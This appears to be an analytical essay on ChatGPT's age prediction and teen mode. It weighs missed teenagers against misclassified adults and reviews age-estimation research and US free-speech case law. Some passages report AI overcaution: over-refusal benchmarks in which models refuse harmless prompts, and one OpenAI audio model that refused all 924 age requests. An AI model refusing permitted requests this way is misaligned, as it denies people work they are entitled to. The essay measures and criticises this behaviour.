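| Everyone in the adult tier | 100 million | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| High cut-off (misses 25%, misclassifies 1%) | 25 million | 8 million | 133 | 258 | 508 |
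| Middle (12% and 5%) | 12 million | 40 million | 100 | 160 | 280 |
| Low cut-off (5% and 15%) | 5 million | 120 million | 145 | 170 | 220 |
| Everyone in teen mode | 0 | 800 million | 800 | 800 | 800 |

At these ratios, any of the three sorting schemes is much better than treating everyone alike. Choosing between the middle and low cut-offs is harder. The low one catches 7 million more teenagers but restricts 80 million more adults, or about 11 adults for each extra teenager. It is worth adopting only if missing a teenager is more than about 11 times as bad as misclassifying an adult. Someone who, like Scanlon, objects to letting many small losses outweigh a serious one might choose it even below that ratio.

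It is unclear from the published accounts whether the 12% error rate covers every minor or only those who claimed to be adults. If 60% of teenagers gave their true age, and the system put all of them in teen mode, a 12% error rate overall would mean that it missed 30% of those who lied. It is also unclear which teenagers the system missed. Seventeen-year-olds are usually harder for software to tell from adults than thirteen-year-olds are. They also probably lose least by being missed, so twelve million missed teens would be much less worrying if most of them were about to turn 18.

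### Adult accounts that wrote like 13-year-olds

Common Sense Media looked at the younger end of that range by registering several accounts with an age of 19 and then writing as young adolescents. Over seven days, its testers sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They asked about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and mentioned needing a lift and their parents' permission.

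ChatGPT kept the accounts in the adult tier even after the testers said outright that they were 13 and in middle school, and it never asked them to verify their age. Its replies did take their age into account, and one began "At 13, people can also be", Fowler reports. Common Sense Media worries that a parent who reads such a reply will assume that the teen protections are on.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that half of all minors claim to be adults when they sign up. The accounts registered as adult would then belong to 50 million minors and 800 million adults. A new account in this group would have about a 6% chance of belonging to a minor, so leaving it in the adult tier is reasonable even with a cut-off of 9%. But weak evidence, such as a pattern of use only twice as common among minors as among adults, would raise the probability to 11%, above the cut-off. Repeated talk of lockers and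 middle school should be much stronger evidence, although some parents and teachers write about the same things. A plain statement of being 13 should be stronger still.

So either the software gave these signals little weight, or it needed more than a week of them, or OpenAI's actual cut-off is well above 9%. We can't tell which from this test. The testers were also adults, and other signals may have led the software to classify them as adults. For example, at least one of the accounts had a paid subscription, which is probably more common among adults.

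The test also doesn't give an error rate. Even if there were ten independent accounts and the software missed all ten, it might still catch about a quarter of such teenagers within a week. The test does show fairly well that a child can say "I'm 13" repeatedly without any effect on the account, and this seems easy to fix. OpenAI could treat such a statement as grounds for switching to teen mode or asking for proof of age. Some adults would trigger this by writing fiction or asking on a child's behalf, but they could appeal. New York's new law already accepts a user's own word when they claim to be a minor.

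Fowler wants OpenAI either to identify teenagers much faster or to require stronger age checks before anyone gets access. Faster identification would burden adults less, if the software can do it.

### Detecting minors from conversation

Chats can reveal a good deal about a user's age. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to identify minors from the conversation alone. They created 8,328 conversations in Chinese, about half from anonymised requests for emotional support and the rest from school textbooks and adult courses. None of the 1,665 conversations in the final test stated the user's age or stage of life. The adults were deliberately confusing cases, such as university students and people studying for professional exams.

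Their system has a language model follow a fixed procedure. The model must tie each clue to the person writing, so that a mother who mentions her son's exams doesn't count as a pupil, and quote the words it relies on. If the evidence is insufficient, it treats the user as an adult.

The system identified 90.4% of the minors, and 93.6% of the people it flagged were minors. The same language model with a simple prompt identified 88.2% of the minors, and 83.2% of the people it flagged were minors. The procedure therefore helped mainly by reducing the number of adults wrongly flagged as minors.

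The 93.6% would be lower on ChatGPT, because half the people in the test were minors. Based on the published figures, the system misclassified about 6% of the adults. With 100 million minors and 800 million adults, it would correctly flag about 90 million minors and wrongly flag about 50 million adults, who would make up about 35% of the users in teen mode. Ordinary adults would be easier to recognise than those in the test, so the true share might be lower. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues built clues to the user's stage of life into every test conversation, and many real chats, such as requests for help with spreadsheet formulas, contain none.

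When the researchers removed the parts of the system that supplied similar past cases and other context, it caught slightly more minors (92.3%) but misclassified about 14% of adults. At ChatGPT's scale, that would mean about 35 more misclassified adults for every extra minor caught. The change would be worthwhile only if missing a minor is more than 35 times as bad as misclassifying an adult.

People also find the task hard. Fifty adults aged 20 to 30 read 40 of the conversations, chosen to include many difficult ones, and were right 72.6% of the time on average. On the most ambiguous conversations they were right 54.8% of the time, little better than chance. A company therefore can't assume that human reviewers would settle the doubtful cases, though reviewers who could see a whole account might do better. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their system alone for automatic decisions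 with serious consequences, and they want users to be able to appeal.

### Estimating age from speech

Young children often talk to a chatbot instead of typing. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of American children aged about 5 to 11 to language models that accept audio, and asked whether the speaker was over 13. The models answered wrongly between 2.5% and 42.5% of the time, depending on the model and the type of recording.

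The lowest and highest error rates both came from OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview, which was wrong 2.5% of the time with 30-second clips and 42.5% of the time with six-second ones. Accuracy also depended on hearing the voice. When GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got only a transcript of the longer clips, each classed more than half of the children as over 13. Many voice products still turn speech into text first, which discards the best clue to a child's age.

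A low error rate is much less reassuring when a child can try repeatedly. In recordings with various kinds of background noise, Gemini gave the wrong answer 6.1% of the time. But the researchers asked it about each child 27 times, and 68% of the children passed as over 13 at least once. A child who can retry an age check similarly gets more chances to pass, so a company should limit attempts or combine their results.

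A product must also decide how to treat users whose age the model fails to judge. GPT-4o often refused to judge the six-second clips or returned an error message, and 42.5% of the answers it did give were wrong. Treating every non-answer as a child would lower the error rate to 14.7%, while treating every non-answer as an adult would raise it to 80.1%. Defaulting to the safer experience can therefore do more for children than using a better model, though it also restricts every adult whom the model fails to judge.

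Stewart and colleagues also found failures that ordinary monitoring would have missed, so an age check that worked when a company tested it may later stop working without anyone noticing. In one case, faulty software garbled the recordings before they reached Gemini. Gemini's age estimates for a group of children then averaged 37, when their real average age was 7, and it confidently described their voices as mature. Later, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o Audio Preview with a model that refused all 924 requests to say whether a speaker was over 13.

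The researchers reduced the errors by counting a child as over 13 only if the model both answered yes and separately estimated an age of at least 13. The error rate then fell below 3% in 10 of 12 combinations of model and recording. However, all the speakers were children, so the study can't show how many adults such a rule would restrict, and a model that always answered no would have had a perfect score. The models are also old, and none was built specifically to judge age from voices. The results are therefore more useful for understanding how speech checks fail than for estimating how often current ones do.

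### Estimating age from faces

Age estimation from faces has the longest record of independent testing, and it matters for ChatGPT because a selfie is one way to leave teen mode. In 2014, the best software tested by NIST, the US standards institute, was wrong by 4.3 years on average. NIST now runs a continuing evaluation. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), its first report, covered six products. Hanaoka said at the time that performance varied widely and that all six had room for improvement.

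One NIST test imitates a shop that asks for identification from anyone who looks under 25. The important error is passing someone of about 17 without a further check. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST* reports that this error rate ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% in 2024. By May 2026 the best product had reached 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. This is a big improvement, but it relies on a seven-year margin, and every adult who looks under 25 has to prove their age another way.

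Results without such a margin are much weaker. For children aged 13 to 16, a product from the British company Yoti had the lowest average error in October 2024, at 1.88 years. It correctly placed only 57% of them in that age range, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Suppose errors at around 18 are the same size on average and follow a bell curve. If a selfie check passed everyone it estimated to be 18 or over, about a third of people who had just turned 17 would pass. Raising the pass mark to 21 would cut that to less than 5%, but about two thirds of people who had just turned 20 would fail and need to show a document.

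Real errors probably don't follow a bell curve closely. Under the same assumptions, almost no 17-year-old would appear to be 25, yet even the best product in 2026 passed 1.7% of them. The software must greatly overestimate some people's ages, and a wider margin doesn't fully protect against that.

According to Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers*, the Australian trial similarly described a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit. Software was most uncertain about cases such as people aged 17.8 and 18.2. Outside a reasonable margin, according to the trial, the chance of a wrong decision approaches zero. The government concluded from the trial that age checks are practical and effective.

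The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, re-analysed the trial's data and disagreed. It claims that no commercially viable product met real-world requirements, and that one recommended system would treat more than 40% of 10-year-olds as over 16. The analysis is preliminary and the group has a clear position on the issue, but the claim about 10-year-olds is specific enough to check. If that claim is right, at least one product often misjudged children six years below the limit, where the trial's summary would lead a reader to expect almost no mistakes.

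Accuracy also differs between groups. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* found that some systems were less accurate near the age limits for people who were not white, older adults and people who appeared female. The data included too few Indigenous Australians to give much confidence in the results for them. Poor lighting, odd camera angles and partly covered faces also caused more errors. *New report tests digital age checks in Australia*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, adds that the trial often found more false positives among people with darker skin and among those aged 16 to 20. NIST's results suggest that the gaps between groups are narrowing in the newest products.

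An average error rate can hide differences between groups. If a selfie check works less well for darker faces, more Black teenagers may pass as adults, or more Black adults may fail and have to upload a document, depending on which way the software errs. A company would need to publish both error rates for each group to show whether this is happening.

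## Measuring and limiting the cost to adults

An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager cannot get some answers without proving their age. American courts have argued for more than a century about how far a rule meant to protect children may restrict adults, mostly in cases about sex in books and magazines.

### From the most susceptible reader to separate rules

Henry Scott, a metal broker in Wolverhampton, England, sold a pamphlet to discredit the Catholic Church. It printed sexual questions that priests supposedly asked in confession. In Regina v. Hicklin (1868), the judges held that his motive was irrelevant and that a text was obscene if it tended to corrupt people who were open to immoral influence and might get hold of it. Some American courts adopted this test and applied it to isolated passages, so that everyone's reading had to suit the most easily corrupted reader. The federal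 judge Learned Hand complained in 1913 that this could reduce the treatment of sex to the standard of a child's library.

The US Supreme Court rejected the Hicklin test in *Roth v. United States* (1957) because it could outlaw serious writing about sex. Juries had to ask instead how a work as a whole would affect the average person. The Court still upheld the conviction of Samuel Roth, a New York publisher. It was unclear who counted towards the average, since Roth's trial judge had told the jury to consider the whole community, including children. In *Pinkus v. United States* (1978), the Court told judges to exclude children but allowed them to include unusually sensitive adults.

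Four months before *Roth*, the Court decided *Butler v. Michigan* (1957). Michigan had made it a crime to sell anyone a book that might corrupt the young, and a court fined Alfred Butler $100 for selling one to a police officer. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the law left adults with "only what is fit for children" and compared it to burning down a house to roast a pig. Michigan already had another law against selling such books to minors, so it could protect them without restricting adults.

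Sam Ginsberg, a Long Island shopkeeper, sold "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy. New York's law covered only buyers under 17, so he could legally have sold the same magazines to anyone older. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), citing parents' authority over their children and the state's interest in children's welfare. New York didn't have to prove that the magazines did harm, as long as its legislature could rationally think they might. The law also excused a seller who made an honest mistake about a buyer's age after making a reasonable attempt to check it.

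This split limit placed almost no burden on adults, because a shopkeeper can usually recognise an adult at a glance and nobody records the check.

### Age checks online

In 1996, when Congress made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online, websites could not tell a visitor's age at a glance. The law gave a defence to people who checked ages, but most non-commercial sites could not afford to, and there was little evidence that checks stopped minors from posing as adults. In Reno v. ACLU (1997) the Supreme Court held that the rules violated free speech. The key passage, quoted in IT Law Wiki's *Reno v. ACLU*, repeats Frankfurter's phrase and rejects any burden on adult speech if a less restrictive method would protect children at least as well. In 2004 the Court used similar reasoning against a second federal law, because parents could install filtering software instead.

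A 2023 Texas law requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025).

The justices disagreed mainly about how strictly courts should review such a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains the two standards. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling purpose, and few laws pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, the purpose need only be important, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

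Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that adults have a right to see the material but no right to see it without proving their age, so the burden on them is incidental. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that adults would have to give a website details of themselves and their viewing habits, which the site might sell or lose to hackers, and that this would deter some of them. She thought Texas might well win under strict scrutiny too, but objected that the majority's test does not require a state to look for a method that burdens adults less.

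Paxton gives limited guidance on chatbots. A law like Texas's would not cover ChatGPT, because sexual material makes up far less than a third of what it writes. The Court has let lawmakers set different limits for adults and minors only for sexual material. In 2011 it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. Much of teen mode concerns other subjects, such as violent role-play, extreme dieting and emotional dependence. A law that made adults prove their age before a chatbot could express affection for them would be much more open to constitutional challenge than the Texas law. The majority in Paxton also declined to decide whether Texas can make a website check ages for its non-sexual pages.

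Lawmakers could answer that rules on companion chatbots regulate product design rather than speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI, was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. If higher courts agree, much of the free-speech objection disappears. Otherwise, laws such as New York's may have to pass strict scrutiny.

The First Amendment restrains governments, so none of these cases limits what OpenAI does voluntarily. An adult whom the company wrongly places in teen mode can't rely on *Butler* to get out.

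### Answers withheld

Adults began to report this mistake during OpenAI's tests of age prediction in late 2025. When the worldwide rollout began in January, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* found paying subscribers among the adults reporting it. Some adults were still complaining when ChatGPT for Teens launched in August, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *ChatGPT for Teens je chatbot pro nezletilé*. These anecdotes show that the mistake happens and that OpenAI had not eliminated it after seven months, but we can't estimate a rate from them, because an adult who never asks for anything restricted may not notice the change.

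A study of how people use ChatGPT gives a rough idea of how much a typical misclassified adult loses. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues (2025), some of them at OpenAI, counted about 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users. They classed 0.4% of messages as games and role-play and 1.9% as relationships and personal reflection.

- 18 billion ÷ 700 million ≈ 26 messages per person per week
- 26 × 0.4% ≈ 0.1 messages about games or role-play
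- 26 × 1.9% ≈ 0.5 messages about relationships or personal reflection

So the average adult would send a message about games or role-play about once every ten weeks, and teen mode would allow many of these messages. If 40 million adults are in teen mode by mistake, as in the earlier illustration, they would still send about 4 million such messages a week. The loss is also very uneven. Someone who writes romantic fiction with ChatGPT every evening may run into the limits each time, while most of the 40 million would lose almost nothing.

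Even adults whom the software correctly identifies as adults can lose answers, because chatbots refuse some harmless requests from everyone. Researchers have measured these refusals better than they have measured teen mode. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright and GPT-4 about 6%. *OR-Bench* (Justin Cui and colleagues, 2024) used 80,000 such prompts and found that models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too.

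Both tests used prompts likely to confuse a model, and the models tested are old. With less deceptive prompts, the refusal rate can be very low. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 refused well under 1% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, though the company was testing its own product.

Someone could measure what teen mode adds by sending the same harmless requests from adults to a teen account and an adult account and comparing the answers. The tests of ChatGPT's teen mode described earlier looked mainly for missed dangers.

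One benefit for misclassified adults is that OpenAI shows no advertisements in accounts it believes belong to minors. The company so loses advertising income when it places an adult in teen mode and gains some when it misses a teenager. This gives it a reason to set the cut-off higher than the harms alone would justify, though lawsuits over injured teenagers give it a reason to lower it.

### Time and identity data

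OpenAI's help page doesn't list how long it takes to appeal by sending Persona a selfie or an identity document. If each appeal took five minutes, 40 million appeals would take about 3.3 million hours in total, though the burden on each person would be small.

Some adults may have no way to appeal. Adults can verify their age at any time if a new prediction moves them out of the adult version. For others, the help page says only that availability varies by account, and it describes a fault that showed the option in the phone apps to people who couldn't use it. An adult who entered the wrong birth year when signing up could be among those who can't appeal.

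People who appeal must also share personal data. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI never receives it. People may cover identity numbers, but their name, photo and date of birth must be visible. TechRadar reported in January that Persona would give OpenAI only a yes or no, but according to the current help page, OpenAI receives the person's date of birth or an estimate of their age. That is more than it needs to choose between two sets of rules.

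A breach does much less damage when a company deletes documents quickly. Suppose 20 million adults each upload one document, spread evenly over a year. If Persona keeps each document for seven days, a thief who broke in would find about 380,000. If it kept them all, the thief would find up to 20 million.

The protection fails if another copy survives. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had attacked a customer-support contractor and might have seen about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor had used the documents to review appeals about age, so the victims included people in much the same position as an adult stuck in teen mode. This breach is a documented harm, unlike the fears of the people TechRadar quotes, though we can't tell from one incident how often such breaches happen.

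### Lost anonymity and people who leave

An age check can put people off even if nobody steals anything. TechRadar quoted a Reddit user who threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. This is weak evidence that users would leave, since people often stay after threatening to go.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with AI companions. One writer had stopped using a platform after it put them in a restricted mode and asked to verify their face. They feared that hackers might get the data or that someone might identify them.

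The study can't show how adults react, because the researchers selected posts that seemed to come from teenagers. They used a language model to judge this from clues such as mentions of school and parents, and never verified anyone's age. They also didn't count how many posts contained objections to age checks. The writer who left may have been a teenager the platform had classified correctly, in which case the check drove away someone it was supposed to protect.

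Better measurements exist for pornography. David Lang and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches in American states with and without age-check laws. After a law took effect, searches for the largest complying site fell by 51%, while searches for the largest non-complying site rose by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else, rose by 24%. The complying site often obeyed the law by blocking the whole state, so the fall doesn't show how many people would refuse an age check. The study also can't separate adults from minors. But it is good evidence that many people look for a way round a restriction, and that some turn to sites that ignore the law.

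People in Britain reacted similarly when age checks for pornography became compulsory in July 2025. Proton, a VPN company, reported that its British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400%. That figure describes a short surge at one company with an interest in publicising it, so it is weak evidence about lasting use.

A VPN is less useful against ChatGPT's teen mode, which is tied to the account and not just the user's location, so an annoyed adult is more likely to try another chatbot. Thubron points out that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, has a "Spicy" mode and looser safeguards. If any adults left ChatGPT, they were too few to stop its growth in 2026. We don't know how many left or whether they moved to something less safe.

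### OpenAI's adult mode

Adults can also lose something a company would have offered them if it could sort users reliably. In October 2025 Altman promised erotica for verified adults starting in December, under his principle of treating adults like adults. The Decoder reports that he hadn't warned his staff, and that OpenAI had introduced a wellbeing advisory council only hours earlier.

In December Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's apps, said adult mode would be delayed until the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI launched age prediction first, in January. In *ChatGPT will now predict your age*, The Independent expected adult mode to allow erotica and violent scenes in text, images and video, along with franker discussion of sensitive subjects. By March OpenAI had narrowed the plan to text only.

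OpenAI's advisers unanimously opposed the plan when the company briefed them in January. They feared that erotica would make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. The company had already told them it would go ahead. It postponed the launch in early March, saying it wanted to concentrate on other products, and shelved the plan indefinitely later that month.

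The software had classed 12% of minors as adults, which made the plan much riskier. Altman had promised erotica to *verified* adults, but The Independent described age prediction as the tool that would decide who could see adult content. Age prediction and document checks would have very different results. Suppose one in ten adults and one in ten minors want erotica from ChatGPT, which is 80 million adults and 10 million minors on the earlier figures. Suppose also that prediction wrongly restricts 5% of the adults, and that with a document check, a quarter of the adults refuse it and 1% of the minors get through with someone else's document.

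| Who can get erotica | Adults who get it | Adults who want it but don't | Minors who get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 80 million | 0 |
| Anyone predicted to be an adult | 76 million | 4 million | 1.2 million |
| Adults who show a document | 60 million | 20 million | 100,000 |

Relying on prediction would give 16 million more adults access than the document check would, but it would also expose 1.1 million more minors, about one for every 15 additional adults. Most people would probably reject that tradeoff. The document check looks much better, with one exposed minor for every 600 adults, but only if adults accept the loss of privacy. OpenAI chose neither and kept the strict limit on all 80 million.

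Bad sorting was one of several reasons, and may not have been the main one. According to The Decoder, staff worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and users neglecting real relationships. OpenAI was also struggling to allow erotica while blocking scenes of child abuse or sex without consent. Thubron adds that investors were nervous after Grok users made sexual images of real people, some of them minors, and that OpenAI already faced lawsuits over suicides. Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had spoken against the plan. The company later dismissed her for what it says were unrelated reasons, which she disputes.

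A perfect age check would have removed the advisers' worry about minors but not about dependence, which applies to adults too. It would also have done nothing about investors or the company's move towards business customers.

Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reported that the adult content option still had no launch date in September 2026 and that the limits on erotica remained. Adults who send Persona a document can leave teen mode, but they don't get the option that age prediction was supposed to make possible.

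### Ways to reduce the cost

OpenAI currently restricts an account first and then emails the user. It could instead give users a week to appeal before restricting their accounts, unless it had strong evidence that they were minors, such as a user saying they are 13. Some teenagers would get an extra week under the adult rules, but many of them would already have spent months under those rules.

Some adults may soon not need to appeal. OpenAI has never allowed children under 13 to use ChatGPT, so anyone who followed that rule will be at least 18 once their account is five years old. The first accounts will turn five in November 2027. Some children joined before they were 13 and some accounts have changed hands, but a five-year-old account will still be good evidence that its owner is an adult, and checking an account's age requires no new data.

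For everyone else, a proof could reveal only that they are over 18:

- A government office or a bank that already knows the person's age puts a digitally signed statement on their phone.
- When a chatbot asks for proof, the phone shows that it holds a valid statement, without giving a name or date of birth.
- The chatbot checks the signature and records only that the user is an adult.

In a well-designed scheme, the office or bank doesn't learn where the person uses the proof, and the operators of two websites can't tell that the same person has used both. The European Commission published a design along these lines in July 2025 and chose five countries to test it. Such a scheme would address most of Kagan's concern about websites that sell or lose data. It would not help adults who have no smartphone or no official record of their age.

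Anonymity also makes cheating harder to spot. If a company can't tell whether two proofs came from the same adult, one adult could vouch for a hundred teenagers. Single-use proofs and a daily limit would reduce this, although a parent could still unlock one account for a child. New York's law already requires companies to offer a method that keeps the user anonymous to them, so usage there from 2027 should show how often people choose one.

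A teen mode that restricted fewer subjects would help misclassified adults, even those who never appeal. Some of the Reddit users in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing comfort and creative writing along with it. One had used an app to cope with poor mental health until it shut minors out. A narrower teen mode would help teenagers like that too. A company should keep restrictions that prevent serious harm, even if they burden adults, but it could remove those with little evidence behind them.

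All of this would be easier to judge if OpenAI published its error rates, which child-safety campaigners and restricted adults both want, for opposite reasons. According to 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*, child-safety groups complained to Engadget that OpenAI had not published them.

Without OpenAI's help, outsiders could estimate how often ChatGPT misclassifies adults and teenagers. Every user can see in their settings whether ChatGPT treats them as under 18. A survey company could recruit people whose ages it has already confirmed and ask them what the setting shows. If the true error rate for adults is about 5%, a random sample of roughly 1,800 would usually estimate it to within one percentage point. If the rate for teenagers is 12%, a sample of about 1,000 would usually estimate it to within two points. The survey would have to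 exclude or separately count adults who had already appealed, since their accounts no longer show the original mistake. It would also miss teenagers whose parents don't know they use ChatGPT.

### The child-safety reply

Supporters of strict age checks can reply that all these burdens are small compared with an injury to a child, because an adult who proves their age regains everything they lost, while a teenager who comes to serious harm may never recover. Josh Golin of the campaign group Fairplay also argues, according to 24tv.ua, that social media has already shown what happens when the public trusts companies to protect children.

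The time adults would lose supports this reply, because few people would consider it too much to save a life. If OpenAI checked every adult, not just the 40 million it now misclassifies, another 760 million people would spend five minutes each, or 63 million hours in total. The check might move up to 12 million missed teenagers into teen mode, which would take about five hours of adults' time per teenager. If only one in 1,000 of those teenagers would otherwise have suffered a serious injury, preventing each injury would take about 5,300 hours, or less than three years of full-time work, spread over 63,000 people.

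The one in 1,000 figure is invented, though, and the real benefit may be much smaller. ChatGPT already applies nearly the same rules on suicide and self-harm to teenagers and adults, so moving a teenager into the stricter tier adds little protection against the greatest dangers.

Some adults would also refuse the check. If a quarter did, as in the erotica example, 200 million adults would end up under the teen rules, five times the number assumed to be misclassified today. Checking everyone could therefore leave more adults in teen mode than unreliable software does.

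The reply also relies on the assumption that an adult's loss is never more than an inconvenience. That is fair for someone who wants to flirt with a chatbot and would rather not send a selfie, but much less fair for a woman who wants to ask about leaving a violent husband and is afraid of creating any record with her name on it. If she closes the page rather than provide her passport, she loses advice she may badly need, and she won't appear in any survey of complaints.
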